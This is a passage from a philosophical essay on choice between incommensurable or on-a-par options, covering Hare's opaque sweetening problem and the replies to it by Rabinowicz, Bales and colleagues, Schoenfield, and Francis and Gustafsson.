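This comparison doesn't require utilities. Let v be any assignment of numbers that gives higher-ranked trips higher numbers. Then

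v(*a+*) − v(*b*) = [v(*a+*) − v(*a*)] + [v(*a*) − v(*b+*)] + [v(*b+*) − v(*b*)].

The middle term on the right is Y's advantage on tails, and the other two terms are positive, so X's advantage on heads is larger than Y's on tails whatever numbers we choose. With 100, 99, 1 and 0, X's advantage is 100 and Y's is 98. With 100, 3, 2 and 0, X's is 100 and Y's is 1.

Rabinowicz says that the *ordinal distance* between one pair of items is greater than that between another pair if the numerical difference is greater on every assignment of numbers that fits the ordering. Most distances can't be compared in this way. For example, the distance from first to second place is neither greater nor smaller than the distance from second to fourth. If the numbers are 10, 9, 5 and 0, the first distance is 1 and the second is 9, but if they are 10, 2, 1 and 0, the first is 8 and the second is 2. The argument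 works because one of the intervals it compares lies inside the other.

The Peru-first ordering is *b+*, *b*, *a+*, *a*. Y now does better than X on heads, since *b* ranks above *a+*, but X does better on tails by a larger margin, since *b+* ranks first and *a* ranks last.

| Complete ordering, from highest to lowest | Heads favours | Tails favours | Larger advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a+*, *a*, *b+*, *b* | X | Y | X, on heads |
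| *a+*, (*a*, *b+*), *b* | X | Neither | X, on heads |
| *b+*, (*a+*, *b*), *a* | Neither | X | X, on tails |
| *b+*, *b*, *a+*, *a* | Y | X | X, on tails |
| The other nine | X | X | X, on both |

In every complete ordering, therefore, X has the better outcome on at least one side of the coin, but neither side gives X the better outcome in all the orderings. This is how every complete ordering can rank X higher even though *a+* is not better than *b* and *b+* is not better than *a*.

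Rabinowicz has to assume that when two states are equally probable and favour different acts, one should prefer the act with the larger advantage. Only then do these advantages yield a preference for X. This assumption is much weaker than expected utility theory, because the traveller does not need to measure the advantages or weigh them in proportion to their size. Someone who dreads large regrets, and so gives extra weight to large advantages, will still prefer X, because its advantage is larger. So if every ordering in K is complete, X ranks above Y in all of them and is the better act.

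The same reasoning supports Switch. Suppose an ordering ranks *a* above *b*. Then Z is better than Y if the coin lands heads, and Y is better than Z by the same amount if it lands tails. Since the coin is fair, the two acts tie. They also tie if the ordering ranks *b* above *a*, or ranks the two equally. A critic who rejects Switch for complete orderings would have to explain why the same difference between two trips should count for more when a fair coin lands one way than when it lands the other.

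Ordinal distance can also show that sweetening an act in one state is enough to make it better than Y. Larry Temkin discussed a case in 2012 in which the better act improves on Z in only one state. Suppose this sweetened act gives *a+* on heads and *b* on tails. In the Galápagos-first ordering, its advantage over Y on heads is the distance from *a+* to *b*, which is greater than Y's advantage on tails, the distance from *a* to *b*. In the Peru-first ordering, Y's advantage on heads is the distance from *b* to *a+*, which is smaller than the sweetened act's advantage on tails, the distance from *b* to *a*. The sweetened act also ranks higher in the remaining orderings. Dominance as Rabinowicz states it does not give this result, because it requires a better outcome in every state.

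The argument gives no definite answer if the coin is biased. If tails is more probable, Y's smaller advantage in the Galápagos-first ordering counts for more and may outweigh X's larger one. We cannot work out from ordinal distances how large a bias that would take. The earlier calculation could put limits on the bias because it used expected utilities, which require stronger assumptions about the traveller's preferences.

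### From the better act to the permissible choice

Although X is better, it doesn't yet follow that the traveller must choose it. In 2008, Rabinowicz tentatively proposed that an option is worth choosing if, in some permissible ordering, no alternative ranks above it. Y fails this test because X ranks above it in every permissible ordering.

The proposal resembles Levi's rule but differs when incomplete orderings are permissible. Take Mira, the collector who could refuse both trades although no completion ranked her present collection first. If she may leave all three bundles unranked, nothing ranks above her present collection in that ordering, and she may keep it. If she may not leave them unranked, the proposal implies, as Levi's rule does, that she should take one of the trades.

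### Whether preferences contain value judgements

The main objection to the analysis concerns people who know that two items are on a par. Such a traveller believes that the Galápagos trip isn't better than the Peru trip but that it is permissible to prefer it. If they prefer it for reasons, they presumably think the reasons for it are stronger. But that sounds like judging it to be better, which they deny. Rabinowicz (2011), in another paper called *Value Relations*, credits the objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud.

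If they were right, the argument about X and Y would also face a problem. Every complete ordering of the trips contains either a preference between *a* and *b* or indifference between them. If preferring a trip meant judging it better, and being indifferent meant judging the trips equally good, every complete ordering would involve a false judgement about trips that are on a par. A well-informed traveller could then hold only incomplete orderings, and the argument from ordinal distance would have no permissible complete orderings to apply to.

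One reply is that the traveller can regard the weights behind a preference as optional. A traveller who gives wildlife more weight than ruins may find the reasons for the Galápagos stronger, while recognising that the opposite weighting would be just as reasonable. They can then prefer the Galápagos without thinking that everyone ought to, which on the fitting-attitudes analysis is enough to deny that it is better.

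In his second reply, Rabinowicz revises his account of preference. He had treated a preference as an attitude towards two items at once, namely a disposition to choose one over the other. He now suggests that to prefer i to j is to favour i to a greater degree. A traveller can favour the Galápagos more than Peru without judging which is better, just as a person can be more afraid of spiders than of heights without having compared the two. Rabinowicz (2012) presents the same account in *Value Relations Revisited*.

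This change also helps with transitivity. Many philosophers think that "better" is transitive by its meaning, but in the 2008 model it is transitive only because permissible preferences are. If the transitivity of preferences is merely a rational requirement on dispositions to choose, it seems too weak a basis for a truth about meaning, as Rabinowicz admitted at the time. If preferring means favouring more, preferences are transitive because "more" is. But the change also loosens the connection between preference and choice. Hare asked what an agent should do, and someone who favours X more than Y still needs a reason to act on that attitude.

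Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, argues that Rabinowicz's replies fail. He proposes that when two items are on a par, the opposing preferences are permissible only in a relative sense, and he bases this on the difference between sufficient and decisive reason for a preference. Even so, the reply from optional weights seems strong enough for the holiday case. A traveller who says "I care more about wildlife, but I needn't" doesn't contradict themselves by adding that neither trip is better. But their preference for X doesn't depend on how much they care about wildlife, so they can also judge that everyone ought to prefer X.

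Johan Gustafsson has raised a separate objection, which *Value and Preference Relations* (2016) discusses. He holds that every value relation should have a corresponding preference relation, as betterness corresponds to preference and equal goodness to indifference. On Rabinowicz's analysis, parity has no corresponding preference relation, since it consists in the permissibility of two opposite preferences. It isn't clear why parity should have one. A law can permit people to drive or to walk without there being a third way of travelling that corresponds to having that choice. Even if Gustafsson is right about parity, the claim that X is better than Y uses only betterness, which does have a corresponding preference relation.

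## Permissible orderings that keep a gap

The argument from ordinal distance applies to travellers who have ranked all four trips, but Hare's traveller has not, and this does not seem to be a mistake. On Rabinowicz's analysis, X is not better than Y if even one permissible ordering leaves the two unranked.

### The critic's ordering

In the traveller's own ordering, X has no advantage however the coin lands, and there are no ordinal distances to compare, because Rabinowicz defines them only for complete orderings. A critic can conclude that the traveller may have a gap between X and Y too, which would make the acts incommensurable. Rabinowicz accepts that this is a weak point in his argument.

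The critic can also use orderings with fewer gaps. Suppose a traveller prefers *a+* to *b* but has a gap between *b+* and *a*. X then has an advantage on heads, but the traveller can't say whether it outweighs what is at stake on tails.

However, no ordering with a gap among the four trips gives Y an advantage. Y has an advantage only if *a* ranks above *b+* or *b* ranks above *a+*, and either preference settles the order of all four trips, as Rabinowicz points out in a note. So the critic is arguing that a traveller with gaps may have no sufficient reason to prefer X, not arguing for Y.

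Rabinowicz first replies that gaps need not be permissible in every case. If a well-informed person had to rank the outcomes one way or another, K would contain only complete orderings of them, and X would be better. One such case is enough to refute the general principle that an act is better only if it has a better outcome in some state. The reply doesn't help with the holidays, since Hare's problem begins with a traveller who has gaps and seems entitled to them.

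### Filling the gaps permissibly

His second reply is that even if a gap is permissible, it may also be permissible to fill it with a preference in either direction or with indifference.

To turn this into an argument, Rabinowicz defines completions relative to a set of items. A permissible completion with respect to the four trips must fill every gap among those trips, but it may have gaps elsewhere. The full domain may contain pairs that nobody ought to rank, such as a person and an event. If a completion had to rank everything, one such pair would mean that no ordering had a permissible completion.

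**Well-roundedness** is the condition that if a permissible ordering has permissible completions with respect to a set of items, it ranks one item at least as high as another exactly when all those completions do.

The condition has to hold for every set of items in the domain. The reply then has four steps:

1. The traveller's ordering has permissible completions with respect to the four trips.
2. All of those completions rank X above Y, by the argument from ordinal distance.
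3. A permissible ordering has to be well-rounded.
4. So if the traveller's ordering is permissible, it also ranks X above Y.

The traveller may therefore leave the trips unranked but must rank X and Y. By the same reasoning, the traveller must be indifferent between Y and Z, which swaps Y's outcomes between heads and tails, because the two acts tie in every permissible completion. So Switch also holds for orderings with gaps, if the four steps are sound.

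Permissible orderings that leave the trips unranked are not completions with respect to the trips. A critic therefore can't answer the argument by adding such orderings to K, even if some of them rank Y above X, so that the orderings in K no longer agree about the acts. The critic has to deny the first or the third step.

### Does neutrality require a preference for X?

Rabinowicz supports the third step by arguing that someone with a gap they could permissibly fill is neutral between the permissible ways of filling it, so their ordering should contain only the rankings that all those ways share.

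But every ordering satisfies that condition. A completion keeps all the traveller's preferences, so the traveller can't have a preference that the completions don't share. The argument needs the converse, that the traveller has every preference the completions share, and neutrality doesn't obviously require this. A mediator who is neutral between two parties need not hold every opinion the parties have in common. Likewise, a traveller with no preference between X and Y hasn't sided with either destination.

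An earlier draft of the chapter compares a permissible ordering with an ideal but incomplete set of beliefs. Suppose a customer believes that the Tuesday flight goes either to Quito or to Lima, and that passengers need a passport for both. Whichever destination the customer settles on, they will have to believe that Tuesday's passengers need a passport, and if their beliefs are ideal, they already believe it.

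The passport belief in this analogy differs from the preference for X in two ways. First, it follows logically from what the customer already believes, even if the destination is unsettled. The traveller's preference for X follows from their other preferences only if we add principles about acts, and the critic doubts that those principles apply to orderings with gaps. Second, one of the two beliefs about the destination is true, and passengers need a passport whichever it is, whereas no completion is the traveller's true ordering if their gap is genuine. The published chapter drops the analogy and relies on neutrality alone.

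The draft also illustrates well-roundedness with an ordering that ranks i above j and j above k but has a gap between i and k. Every completion ranks i above k, so the ordering is not well-rounded. But it isn't transitive either, and K contains only transitive orderings. The example therefore doesn't show that well-roundedness excludes anything that transitivity allows.

Every reflexive and transitive ordering is the intersection of all its completions, so well-roundedness can exclude more than transitivity does only if some completions are impermissible. In the holiday case, well-roundedness excludes a gap between X and Y because no permissible completion ranks Y at least as high as X. A critic can agree that anyone with a complete ranking of the trips must prefer X, but deny that this restriction on complete orderings also restricts orderings with gaps.

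We need a case that doesn't involve the coin to judge that without begging the question. Suppose it is permissible for a traveller who knows both options well to prefer a trip to Peru to a weekend in a motorway motel, but impermissible to prefer the motel or be indifferent. If it is also permissible to have no view, then Peru is not better than the motel on Rabinowicz's analysis, because one permissible ordering lacks the preference for Peru. The two would be incommensurable even though nobody may prefer the motel. Well-roundedness prevents this. All the permissible completions rank Peru higher, so an ordering with a gap between the two is impermissible, and Peru is better.

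This is a point in favour of the requirement, because without it a mere permission to have no view could stop one item from being better than another. But the requirement also limits the possible value relations. If a gap between two items is permissible, and one can always fill it permissibly, then it must be permissible to prefer either item. That eliminates five of the fifteen relations in Rabinowicz's earlier classification, the ones that combine a permissible gap with:

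- a preference for the first item only;
- a preference for the second item only;
- indifference only;
- indifference and a preference for the first item;
- indifference and a preference for the second item.

One may care slightly, or not at all, about the free magazine on the flight to Peru. But well-roundedness implies that one may not have a gap between the trip with the magazine and the trip without it. Someone who thinks that reasons can permit a preference without requiring it may find this too strict. It does little harm in the magazine case, because the analysis concerns the considered attitudes of well-informed people, and it is hard to imagine a traveller who has thought about the magazine and neither wants it, nor is indifferent to it, nor would rather be without it.

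The critic might accept well-roundedness for outcomes but not for acts. The Galápagos-first ordering ranks X higher because of what happens on heads, and the Peru-first ordering does so because of what happens on tails. A traveller with gaps has neither reason, so the completions seem to support the same conclusion without a shared reason for it.

One can answer that they do share a reason. In both orderings, X's advantage on one side of the coin exceeds Y's on the other by the sum of the two intervals between a sweetened trip and its plain version. The traveller with gaps already prefers each sweetened trip to its plain version. But to count those preferences in favour of X, one has to compare *a+* on heads with *a* on tails, and *b+* on tails with *b* on heads. Someone who insists on comparing the acts state by state won't accept that without an argument for Switch.

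### What the completions add to Switch

Anyone who already accepts Switch for orderings with gaps doesn't need completions, because the earlier argument through Z applies directly to the traveller's own preferences.

Completions matter only in arguing against someone who doubts Switch, as Bales and colleagues would have to. They reject Prospects Determine Permissibility, a principle from Hare's paper. Under this principle, what an agent may do depends only on the possible outcomes of the available acts and how likely the agent thinks each one is. Bales and colleagues also note that their view is in tension with any theory on which two acts are equally desirable whenever they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, as Y and Z do.

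The case from completions has two parts. Ordinal distance makes Y and Z tie for travellers with complete rankings, and well-roundedness extends the tie to travellers with gaps. The critic can accept the first part and reject the second. On that view, a traveller may fill the gap in any direction and will then have to be indifferent between Y and Z, but they don't have to be indifferent while the gap remains.

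That position is consistent, but it is harder to hold than a simple rejection of Switch, because well-roundedness is not about coins or probabilities. The critic must either reject well-roundedness for every kind of item, which brings back the problem with the motel, or explain why acts are an exception. So the completions make it harder to reject Switch for travellers with gaps, but they don't prove Switch to someone who denies that attitudes to unranked outcomes in different states can offset each other.

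Francis and Gustafsson argue for the same indifference without using completions. They introduce a third outcome that is worse than the other two in every respect the agent cares about. In the holiday case, this could be a week at home with food poisoning, which we can call *c*. They also use three equally probable states:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| G2 | *c* | *b* | *a* |
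| G3 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| G4 | *b* | *a* | *c* |

Each act in the table differs from the next by one exchange between two states, and each exchange involves *c* and one of the trips. The argument has three assumptions besides the badness of *c*:

- If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, exchanging the two between equally probable states leaves the agent indifferent.
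- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent can ignore those states when comparing them. This is the Sure-Thing Principle, which Savage introduced.
- Weak preference is transitive.

G1 and G2 both give *b* in S2, so the agent can ignore that state. The acts differ only by swapping *a* and *c* between the other two states, so the agent is indifferent between G1 and G2. For similar reasons, the agent is indifferent between G2 and G3, and between G3 and G4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G1 and G4.

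G1 and G4 both give *c* in S3. If we ignore that state, G1 gives *a* in S1 and *b* in S2, while G4 gives *b* in S1 and *a* in S2. The agent must also be indifferent between these reduced acts, which have the same form as Z and Y. Switch therefore holds for the two trips even though the traveller has a gap between them, and X is preferable to Y by Dominance and transitivity.

The argument is effective because each exchange involves two outcomes that the traveller does rank, so the critic can't reject an exchange by appealing to a gap between the Galápagos and Peru. Francis and Gustafsson add that if the agent were not indifferent to exchanging *a* and *b*, then for any third outcome, the agent would also not be indifferent to exchanging it with at least one of the trips. This would hold even for an outcome as bad as food poisoning.

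Francis and Gustafsson deny that the argument makes the trips comparable. One might think it does, because an agent who can weigh the difference between *a* and *c* on one side of a coin against the same difference on the other side could perhaps also compare the trips by how far each is above *c*. But they reply that the two trips' differences from *c* need not lie on one scale. An apple and an orange are both preferable to poison, but this doesn't settle how to rank the apple against the orange.

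The Sure-Thing Principle is the more vulnerable assumption, because it conflicts with the preferences that Allais described. Rabinowicz avoided Independence for that reason. Francis and Gustafsson think these preferences are irrational. Those who disagree may find well-roundedness more acceptable, but it requires gaps that one may fill, while the argument from the third outcome works whether or not one may fill them.

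### Whether every permissible ordering has a permissible completion

The first step of the reply seems to hold in the holiday example. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that different permissible orderings often come from different ways of weighting several criteria, when nothing fixes how much each criterion counts against the others. A traveller who hasn't decided how much wildlife matters compared with ruins may settle on any of several weightings, each of which would rank the trips.

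But permission to prefer either trip isn't enough, because a completion has to keep all the traveller's preferences, including those between acts. Suppose a traveller has gaps between the destinations but prefers Y to X. A critic who thinks that either act is a permissible choice might also allow this preference. Every permissible ordering that ranks the trips puts X above Y, so this traveller's ordering has no permissible completion with respect to the trips, and well-roundedness does not apply to it.

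By itself, then, well-roundedness rules out having no preference between the acts but allows a preference for Y, which seems worse. The first step has to rule out the preference for Y, which it can do only if it covers every permissible ordering with gaps among the trips. Rabinowicz's observation that one may come to prefer the Galápagos or Peru doesn't show that it covers them all. The traveller who prefers Y may also come to prefer either destination, but would then have to drop the preference for Y.

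A preference does seem defective if no permissible way of making up one's mind about the trips would preserve it. Anyone convinced by this will probably accept well-roundedness for similar reasons. But someone who thinks that only complete rankings commit a traveller to X will not accept the first step in this general form.

### A gap that one must keep

The first step fails completely if the outcomes are radically incomparable, meaning that every permissible ordering has a gap between them. Rabinowicz expects radical incomparability mainly between things of different kinds. The outcomes of acts all belong to one category, and he thinks it is much rarer among them than parity, if it occurs at all.

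His possible example adapts a case from Bales and colleagues. In their version, someone's mother is in a valley that is about to flood, and their father is in foothills that are about to be hit by an avalanche. The child has time to save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. The child would rather have the counselling than not if their mother died, but it doesn't help them choose whom to save.

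Bales and colleagues use the case to show that a gap is not indifference, and they treat parity and incomparability alike. But the counselling improves only one of the two outcomes, and Hare's problem requires an improvement to each. Rabinowicz uses a variant that Luc Bovens suggested to him, in which *a* is the very painful death of one's mother and *b* that of one's father. In *a+* and *b+*, the parent who dies suffers slightly less.

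The child ought to prefer *a+* to *a* and *b+* to *b*. But perhaps the child ought neither to prefer one parent's death to the other's nor to be indifferent about which parent dies. In 2008 Rabinowicz suggested a similar example from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her children to save. He thinks such incomparability may distinguish a genuine dilemma from an ordinary hard choice.

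Graham Oddie questions whether indifference is impermissible. Someone can care deeply about both parents and still be indifferent between the two deaths, even though indifference may sound like not caring who dies. Rabinowicz replies with the mild-sweetening test. If the child were indifferent between *a* and *b*, they would have to prefer *a+* to *b*. They would then prefer their mother's death to their father's because hers would be slightly less painful, and Rabinowicz thinks nobody ought to have that preference.

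This reply assumes that a small difference in suffering can't justify a preference about which parent dies. One could object that if a parent is going to die either way, it is permissible to hope for the less painful death. The assumption is also less plausible for larger differences. If the mother would die in her sleep and the father after days of agony, a child who hoped for the first outcome would not obviously be at fault. So the example supports a required gap only for small improvements, but small improvements are enough to raise Hare's problem.

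If the gap is required, the child's ordering has no permissible completions with respect to the four outcomes, so well-roundedness places no restriction on how the child ranks X and Y. The earlier draft redefined well-roundedness for such cases using *maximal permissible extensions*, which are permissible orderings that fill as many gaps as one may fill. Every ordering of finitely many items has at least one such extension, so the redefined requirement always applies. But in this case the maximal extensions also leave the parents' deaths unranked, so they don't contain the ordinal distances between those deaths that the argument for X needs. The published chapter uses the simpler conditional requirement, which does not cover these outcomes.

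### Switch when outcomes are incomparable

Without completions, one might go back to the direct argument from Dominance and Switch. Rabinowicz finds that Switch now conflicts with another principle that seems just as attractive.

**Incomparability**: two acts are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state.

In the case of the parents, the acts Y and Z are:

| | S1 (heads) | S2 (tails) |
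|---|---|---|
| Y | Father dies very painfully | Mother dies very painfully |
| Z | Mother dies very painfully | Father dies very painfully |

If the two deaths are incomparable, Incomparability implies that Y and Z are also incomparable. But Switch implies that Y and Z are equally good. So the two principles can't both be true if radically incomparable outcomes are possible.

When the outcomes were on a par, Rabinowicz could reject the corresponding principle about incommensurable outcomes, because he could use permissible complete orderings to show how acts could be comparable although their outcomes were not. Here there are no such orderings, but Switch seems just as compelling, since it is hard to see why it should matter whether the mother dies on heads or on tails. Rabinowicz calls the conflict "a paradox I do not know how to resolve".

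Neither the draft nor the published chapter solves the conflict. Rabinowicz first circulated a version in 2016 and had essentially finished it by 2017, but he held it back, hoping to find a solution.

There is a strong case for keeping Switch. Each parent has the same one-half chance of dying under Y as under Z, and would die the same death. X gives each parent that same chance of dying, but with less suffering. A child who chose Y over X would make neither parent safer and would make the death more painful, whichever parent died. From each parent's position before the coin lands, X is preferable. It isn't clear why the child's inability to rank the two deaths should count against this preference.

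The argument from Francis and Gustafsson supports the same conclusion. In the table of four acts, let *c* be the very painful death of both parents, which is worse than both *a* and *b*, and at least as bad in every respect the child cares about. The three exchanges then make the child indifferent between G1 and G4, although the parents' deaths are incomparable. A defender of Incomparability could accept this, because G1 and G4 have the same outcome in S3, so their outcomes are not incomparable in *every* state. But they would have to say that the acts become incomparable once we remove S3, so whether the acts are equally good or incomparable would depend on a state in which their outcomes are the same. This is a considerable drawback, though someone who already rejects the Sure-Thing Principle may be willing to accept it.

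Ralf Bader argues for a more general principle in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), that we should compare lotteries by Stochastic Dominance even when some outcomes are non-comparable. X and Y give the same chance of an outcome at least as good as *a*, and the same chance of one at least as good as *b*. Only X gives any chance of an outcome as good as *a+* or *b+*, so X is better. The calculation is the same for the holidays and for the parents, because it does not depend on whether anyone may fill the gaps.

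Bales and colleagues also treat the two cases alike, but they conclude that either act is permissible in both. Rabinowicz's argument from completions requires only the traveller to prefer X, even though the traveller's and the child's preferences have the same structure, with two sweetenings and four gaps. On this argument, the traveller must prefer X because of rankings they could permissibly adopt but haven't. If the child must also prefer X, the reason must be the two preferences they already have and the equal chances of heads and tails.

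## The objection that no state gives a better outcome

Bales and colleagues think that the traveller may choose Y because, however the coin lands, the traveller does not prefer X's trip to Y's. If the airline announced its schedule before the traveller booked, the traveller would have no preference between the packages. It is hard to see why they must prefer one now, when all they lack is the announcement.

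Rabinowicz states the idea behind this objection as a principle about value.

**Complementary Dominance**: an act is not better than another if in no state does it have a better outcome.

In *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, he grants that intuition favours such principles but argues that it leads us astray in cases like the traveller's.

### Why Dominance does not imply the principle

When the ordering of outcomes is complete, Complementary Dominance follows from Dominance. Suppose X does not have a better outcome than Y in any state. Then, by completeness, Y's outcome is at least as good as X's in every state. So by Dominance, Y is at least as good as X, which means X is not better than Y.

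The proof fails when there are gaps. On heads, *a+* is not better than *b*, but *b* is not at least as good as *a+* either, so Dominance does not apply.

When preferences have gaps, Dominance does not determine whether X ranks above Y. An ordering that ranks acts only where Dominance ranks them satisfies Complementary Dominance and leaves a gap between X and Y. Dominance is also satisfied if one act ranks at least as high as another whenever its expected utility is at least as high in every coherent completion, but this ordering puts X above Y. So anyone who applies Complementary Dominance to orderings with gaps needs an argument for it beyond Dominance.

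Several writers have proposed similar principles about what an agent may choose or prefer. Hare considers one he calls Recognition, and Bales and colleagues defend a close relative, Competitiveness. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends Link, a principle about value that she says could also be put in terms of preference. Francis and Gustafsson formulate Statewise Maximality in order to attack it.

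| Principle | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The agent knows that they have no preference between the results of two acts | They may choose either |
| Competitiveness | In every state, an act's outcome is no worse than that of any alternative | The act is permissible |
| Link | The agent is rationally certain that neither of two acts will bring about more value than the other | Neither act is required |
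| Statewise Maximality | In every state, the agent may lack a preference for the first act's outcome over the second's | They may lack a preference for the first act |

The other half of Link requires an agent to choose an act if they are certain that it will bring about more value. This requirement is uncontroversial, and it does not apply to X and Y.

All four principles allow the traveller to choose Y or to have no preference for X. When Z, which swaps Y's outcomes between heads and tails, is also available, Dominance forbids it because X offers the same trip at a discount whichever way the coin lands. Even stranger, Competitiveness still permits Y, although Y gives exactly the same chances of the same trips as Z.

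### Deferring to a better-informed self

Francis and Gustafsson's main argument for these principles has two steps. First, the traveller can be certain that they would not prefer X to Y if they had full information. Second, anyone who can be certain of this may lack that preference now.

The first step assumes only that learning how the coin landed would not change the traveller's preferences between the trips. The second step seems plausible because a fully informed version of the traveller has the same tastes and knows more. If that version would have no preference, the traveller can hardly be irrational for having none either.

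Schoenfield gives a different reason for the second step, based on what expected value is for. In her example, someone with money to give away must drive to the office of one of two charities. One charity provides meals for homeless people and the other runs an arts programme in a poor school. The two donations are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor doesn't remember which is which and can't find out. The donor then sees a man with a heavy suitcase walking east, and could give him a lift.

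In every completion, going east has the higher expected value. But the donor knows that, whichever charity is in the east, donating to it and helping the man would be no better than donating to the other charity. Schoenfield concludes that the donor may go west, since people care about expected value only because they care about value and don't know which act will produce more of it. She writes that a theory requiring the eastern route has "an expected-value fetish", and compares it to a doctor who insists on spinach rather than kale for a patient who knows that neither is healthier.

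Many people feel that the donor should help the man. Schoenfield suggests that going west might show bad character without being impermissible. She also points out that people are rarely certain that two outcomes are on a par. If the donor thinks that the donations might be equally good, or that one might be better, a theory that respects Link can still recommend going east. The same applies to a traveller who might have an undiscovered ranking of the trips, because any such ranking would put X above Y. So even on Schoenfield's view, a traveller is clearly free to choose Y only if they are certain that the gap is genuine.

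### A different completion in each state

Hare's *deferentialism* turns deferring to an informed self into a general rule. In Doody's rough description, we choose one of the agent's admissible utility functions for each state, within certain constraints, and use the chosen functions to calculate expected utility. An act is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one such choice. Prospectism instead uses the same utility function in every state.

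A traveller who knew the coin had landed heads could fill the gap in their preferences by ranking Peru first, and one who knew it had landed tails could fill it by ranking the Galápagos first. Deferring to both informed selves means using a Peru-first utility function on heads and a Galápagos-first one on tails. As in the earlier example of Nau's functions, let the favoured destination be worth 10, the other 0, and the sweetening 1. X then has an expected utility of 1 and Y has 10, so Y is permissible. Swapping the two functions gives X 11 and Y 0, so X is permissible too.

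Deferentialism does not permit everything. It forbids Z when X is available, because every admissible function ranks *a+* above *a* and *b+* above *b*.

Bales and colleagues like much about deferentialism but think it is too permissive in another case. Suppose one package leads to *a+* however the coin lands, and another to *a* on heads and *b* on tails. They think the agent must choose the first package because it is better on heads and not worse on tails, and they explain this with a stronger principle.

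**Strong Competitiveness**: if some available acts are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. (An act is *competitive* if in every state its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative.)

Deferentialism violates this principle. If we use the Peru-first function for both heads and tails, the first package has an expected utility of 1. The second has a utility of 0 on heads and 10 on tails, so its expected utility is 5. Prospectism also permits the second package, because the same function is used on both sides.

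That probably doesn't count against either theory. A traveller who may choose Peru outright over the discounted Galápagos trip may presumably give up the discount for an even chance of Peru. Francis and Gustafsson identify a more serious problem for the stronger principle.

### Three acts in a circle

Part of Francis and Gustafsson's reply is that deference overgeneralises. Their example, Chancy Sugar, involves only one destination:

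| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | *a+* | *a* |
| Sugar on tails | *a* | *a+* |

The traveller knows that, with full information, they would not be indifferent between these acts, because one is sure to bring the discount and the other is not. But they should be indifferent now, a point Rabinowicz also makes. So an agent can't always adopt an attitude just because their informed self is certain to have it.

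A defender could restrict deference to attitudes that settle what the agent should choose. Francis and Gustafsson reply with the case of someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. An informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be irrational to bet. Schoenfield uses an example of Frank Jackson's with the same structure to explain the appeal of expected value. Pill A will cure a sick child but will probably cause a mild headache. One of pills B and C will cure the child without side effects, and the other will kill the child. An informed self would give the child whichever of B and C is the cure, but someone who doesn't know which it is should give pill A.

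Saving the argument would require permitting deference specifically for the lack of a preference. Schoenfield gives the obvious reason to permit it, which is that a preference for X can't help the traveller get a trip they prefer. Francis and Gustafsson call this the primacy of final outcomes and ask what it amounts to.

The objection is better interpreted as saying that an agent should weigh how much each act gains in the states where its outcome is preferred, and count a state as neutral if neither outcome is preferred. It can't mean that the agent should choose the act most likely to bring a preferred outcome, since a 40% chance of a large prize can be worth a small stake. But an agent who weighs gains this way should prefer an act if its outcome is preferred in one state and there are only preference gaps in the others. Francis and Gustafsson call this principle Strict Statewise Maximality.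 For a choice between two acts, it gives the same verdicts as Strong Competitiveness.

With three equally probable states, it leads to a circle:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | *a+* | *b* | *a* |
| G2 | *a* | *a+* | *b* |
| G3 | *b* | *a* | *a+* |

G1 has a better outcome than G2 in S1, and there are gaps between their outcomes in the other states, so the agent should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, the agent should prefer G2 to G3, because G2 has the better outcome in S2, and G3 to G1, because G3 has the better outcome in S3, with gaps in the other states in both cases. An agent with these preferences who holds G1 would pay a little to swap it for G3, pay again to swap G3 for G2, and pay a third time to get G1 back. But all three acts give a one-in-three chance of each of *a+*, *a* and *b*, so a traveller who considers only the chances of each outcome is indifferent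 between the acts and pays nothing.

When all three acts are available, none of them is competitive, so Strong Competitiveness does not require an impossible choice. The circle appears when the agent chooses between two acts at a time, and such choices are enough for the series of trades.

Competitiveness can still hold, since it only permits acts and never requires a preference. But it loses much of its support, because Bales and colleagues present it as the weaker and more compelling part of a principle that explains our judgement about the two packages, and that principle leads to circular preferences. A defender must explain why a gap is neutral enough to make Y permissible but not neutral enough for a clear advantage in another state to settle the choice.

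### Reasons for and against the sweetened act

Hare argues for choosing X because the sweetening is a reason to choose it, and every reason the traveller has to choose Y is also a reason to choose X. Schoenfield answers that this depends on how we count reasons. The donor's reason for going west might be "to help one of the two charities", which is equally a reason for going east, or "to help whichever charity is in the west", which is not a reason for going east.

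Bales and colleagues give a counterexample to Hare's way of counting reasons. Someone has lost everything in a house fire, and a charity offers them a choice of two boxes. One box contains a voucher for a shop that sells suits, and the other contains a voucher for a shop that sells casual clothes. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and if the coin lands heads, the charity also adds a suit to each box. The right-hand box always contains an extra dollar.

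| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit voucher |

Each box gives an even chance of each voucher and an even chance of the suit, and only the right box contains a dollar. If the only reasons for choosing a box are the chances of getting these items, the right box is better. But this person should choose the left box, because they would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than anything that includes the suit voucher. They would then have clothes for both work and the beach.

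Francis and Gustafsson avoid this difficulty by comparing whole outcomes in each respect the agent cares about. Their example is a choice between law, which pays better, and poetry, which is more fulfilling. The agent has a preference gap between the two careers.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, with $1 more | Lawyer, with $1 more |

Suppose the law pays $100,000 more than poetry. On heads, the plain act pays $99,999 more than the sweetened one, and on tails the sweetened act pays $100,001 more. The sweetened act therefore pays a dollar more on average. It is more fulfilling than the plain act on heads and less fulfilling on tails, by the same amount, so neither act is better for fulfilment overall. The agent cares only about money and fulfilment, so they should prefer the sweetened act.

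The same method gives the right answer about the boxes. The left box provides a suit however the coin lands, because the person can buy one with the voucher on tails, while the right box provides a suit only on heads. The two boxes are equally likely to provide casual clothes. So apart from the dollar, every difference between the boxes favours the left one.

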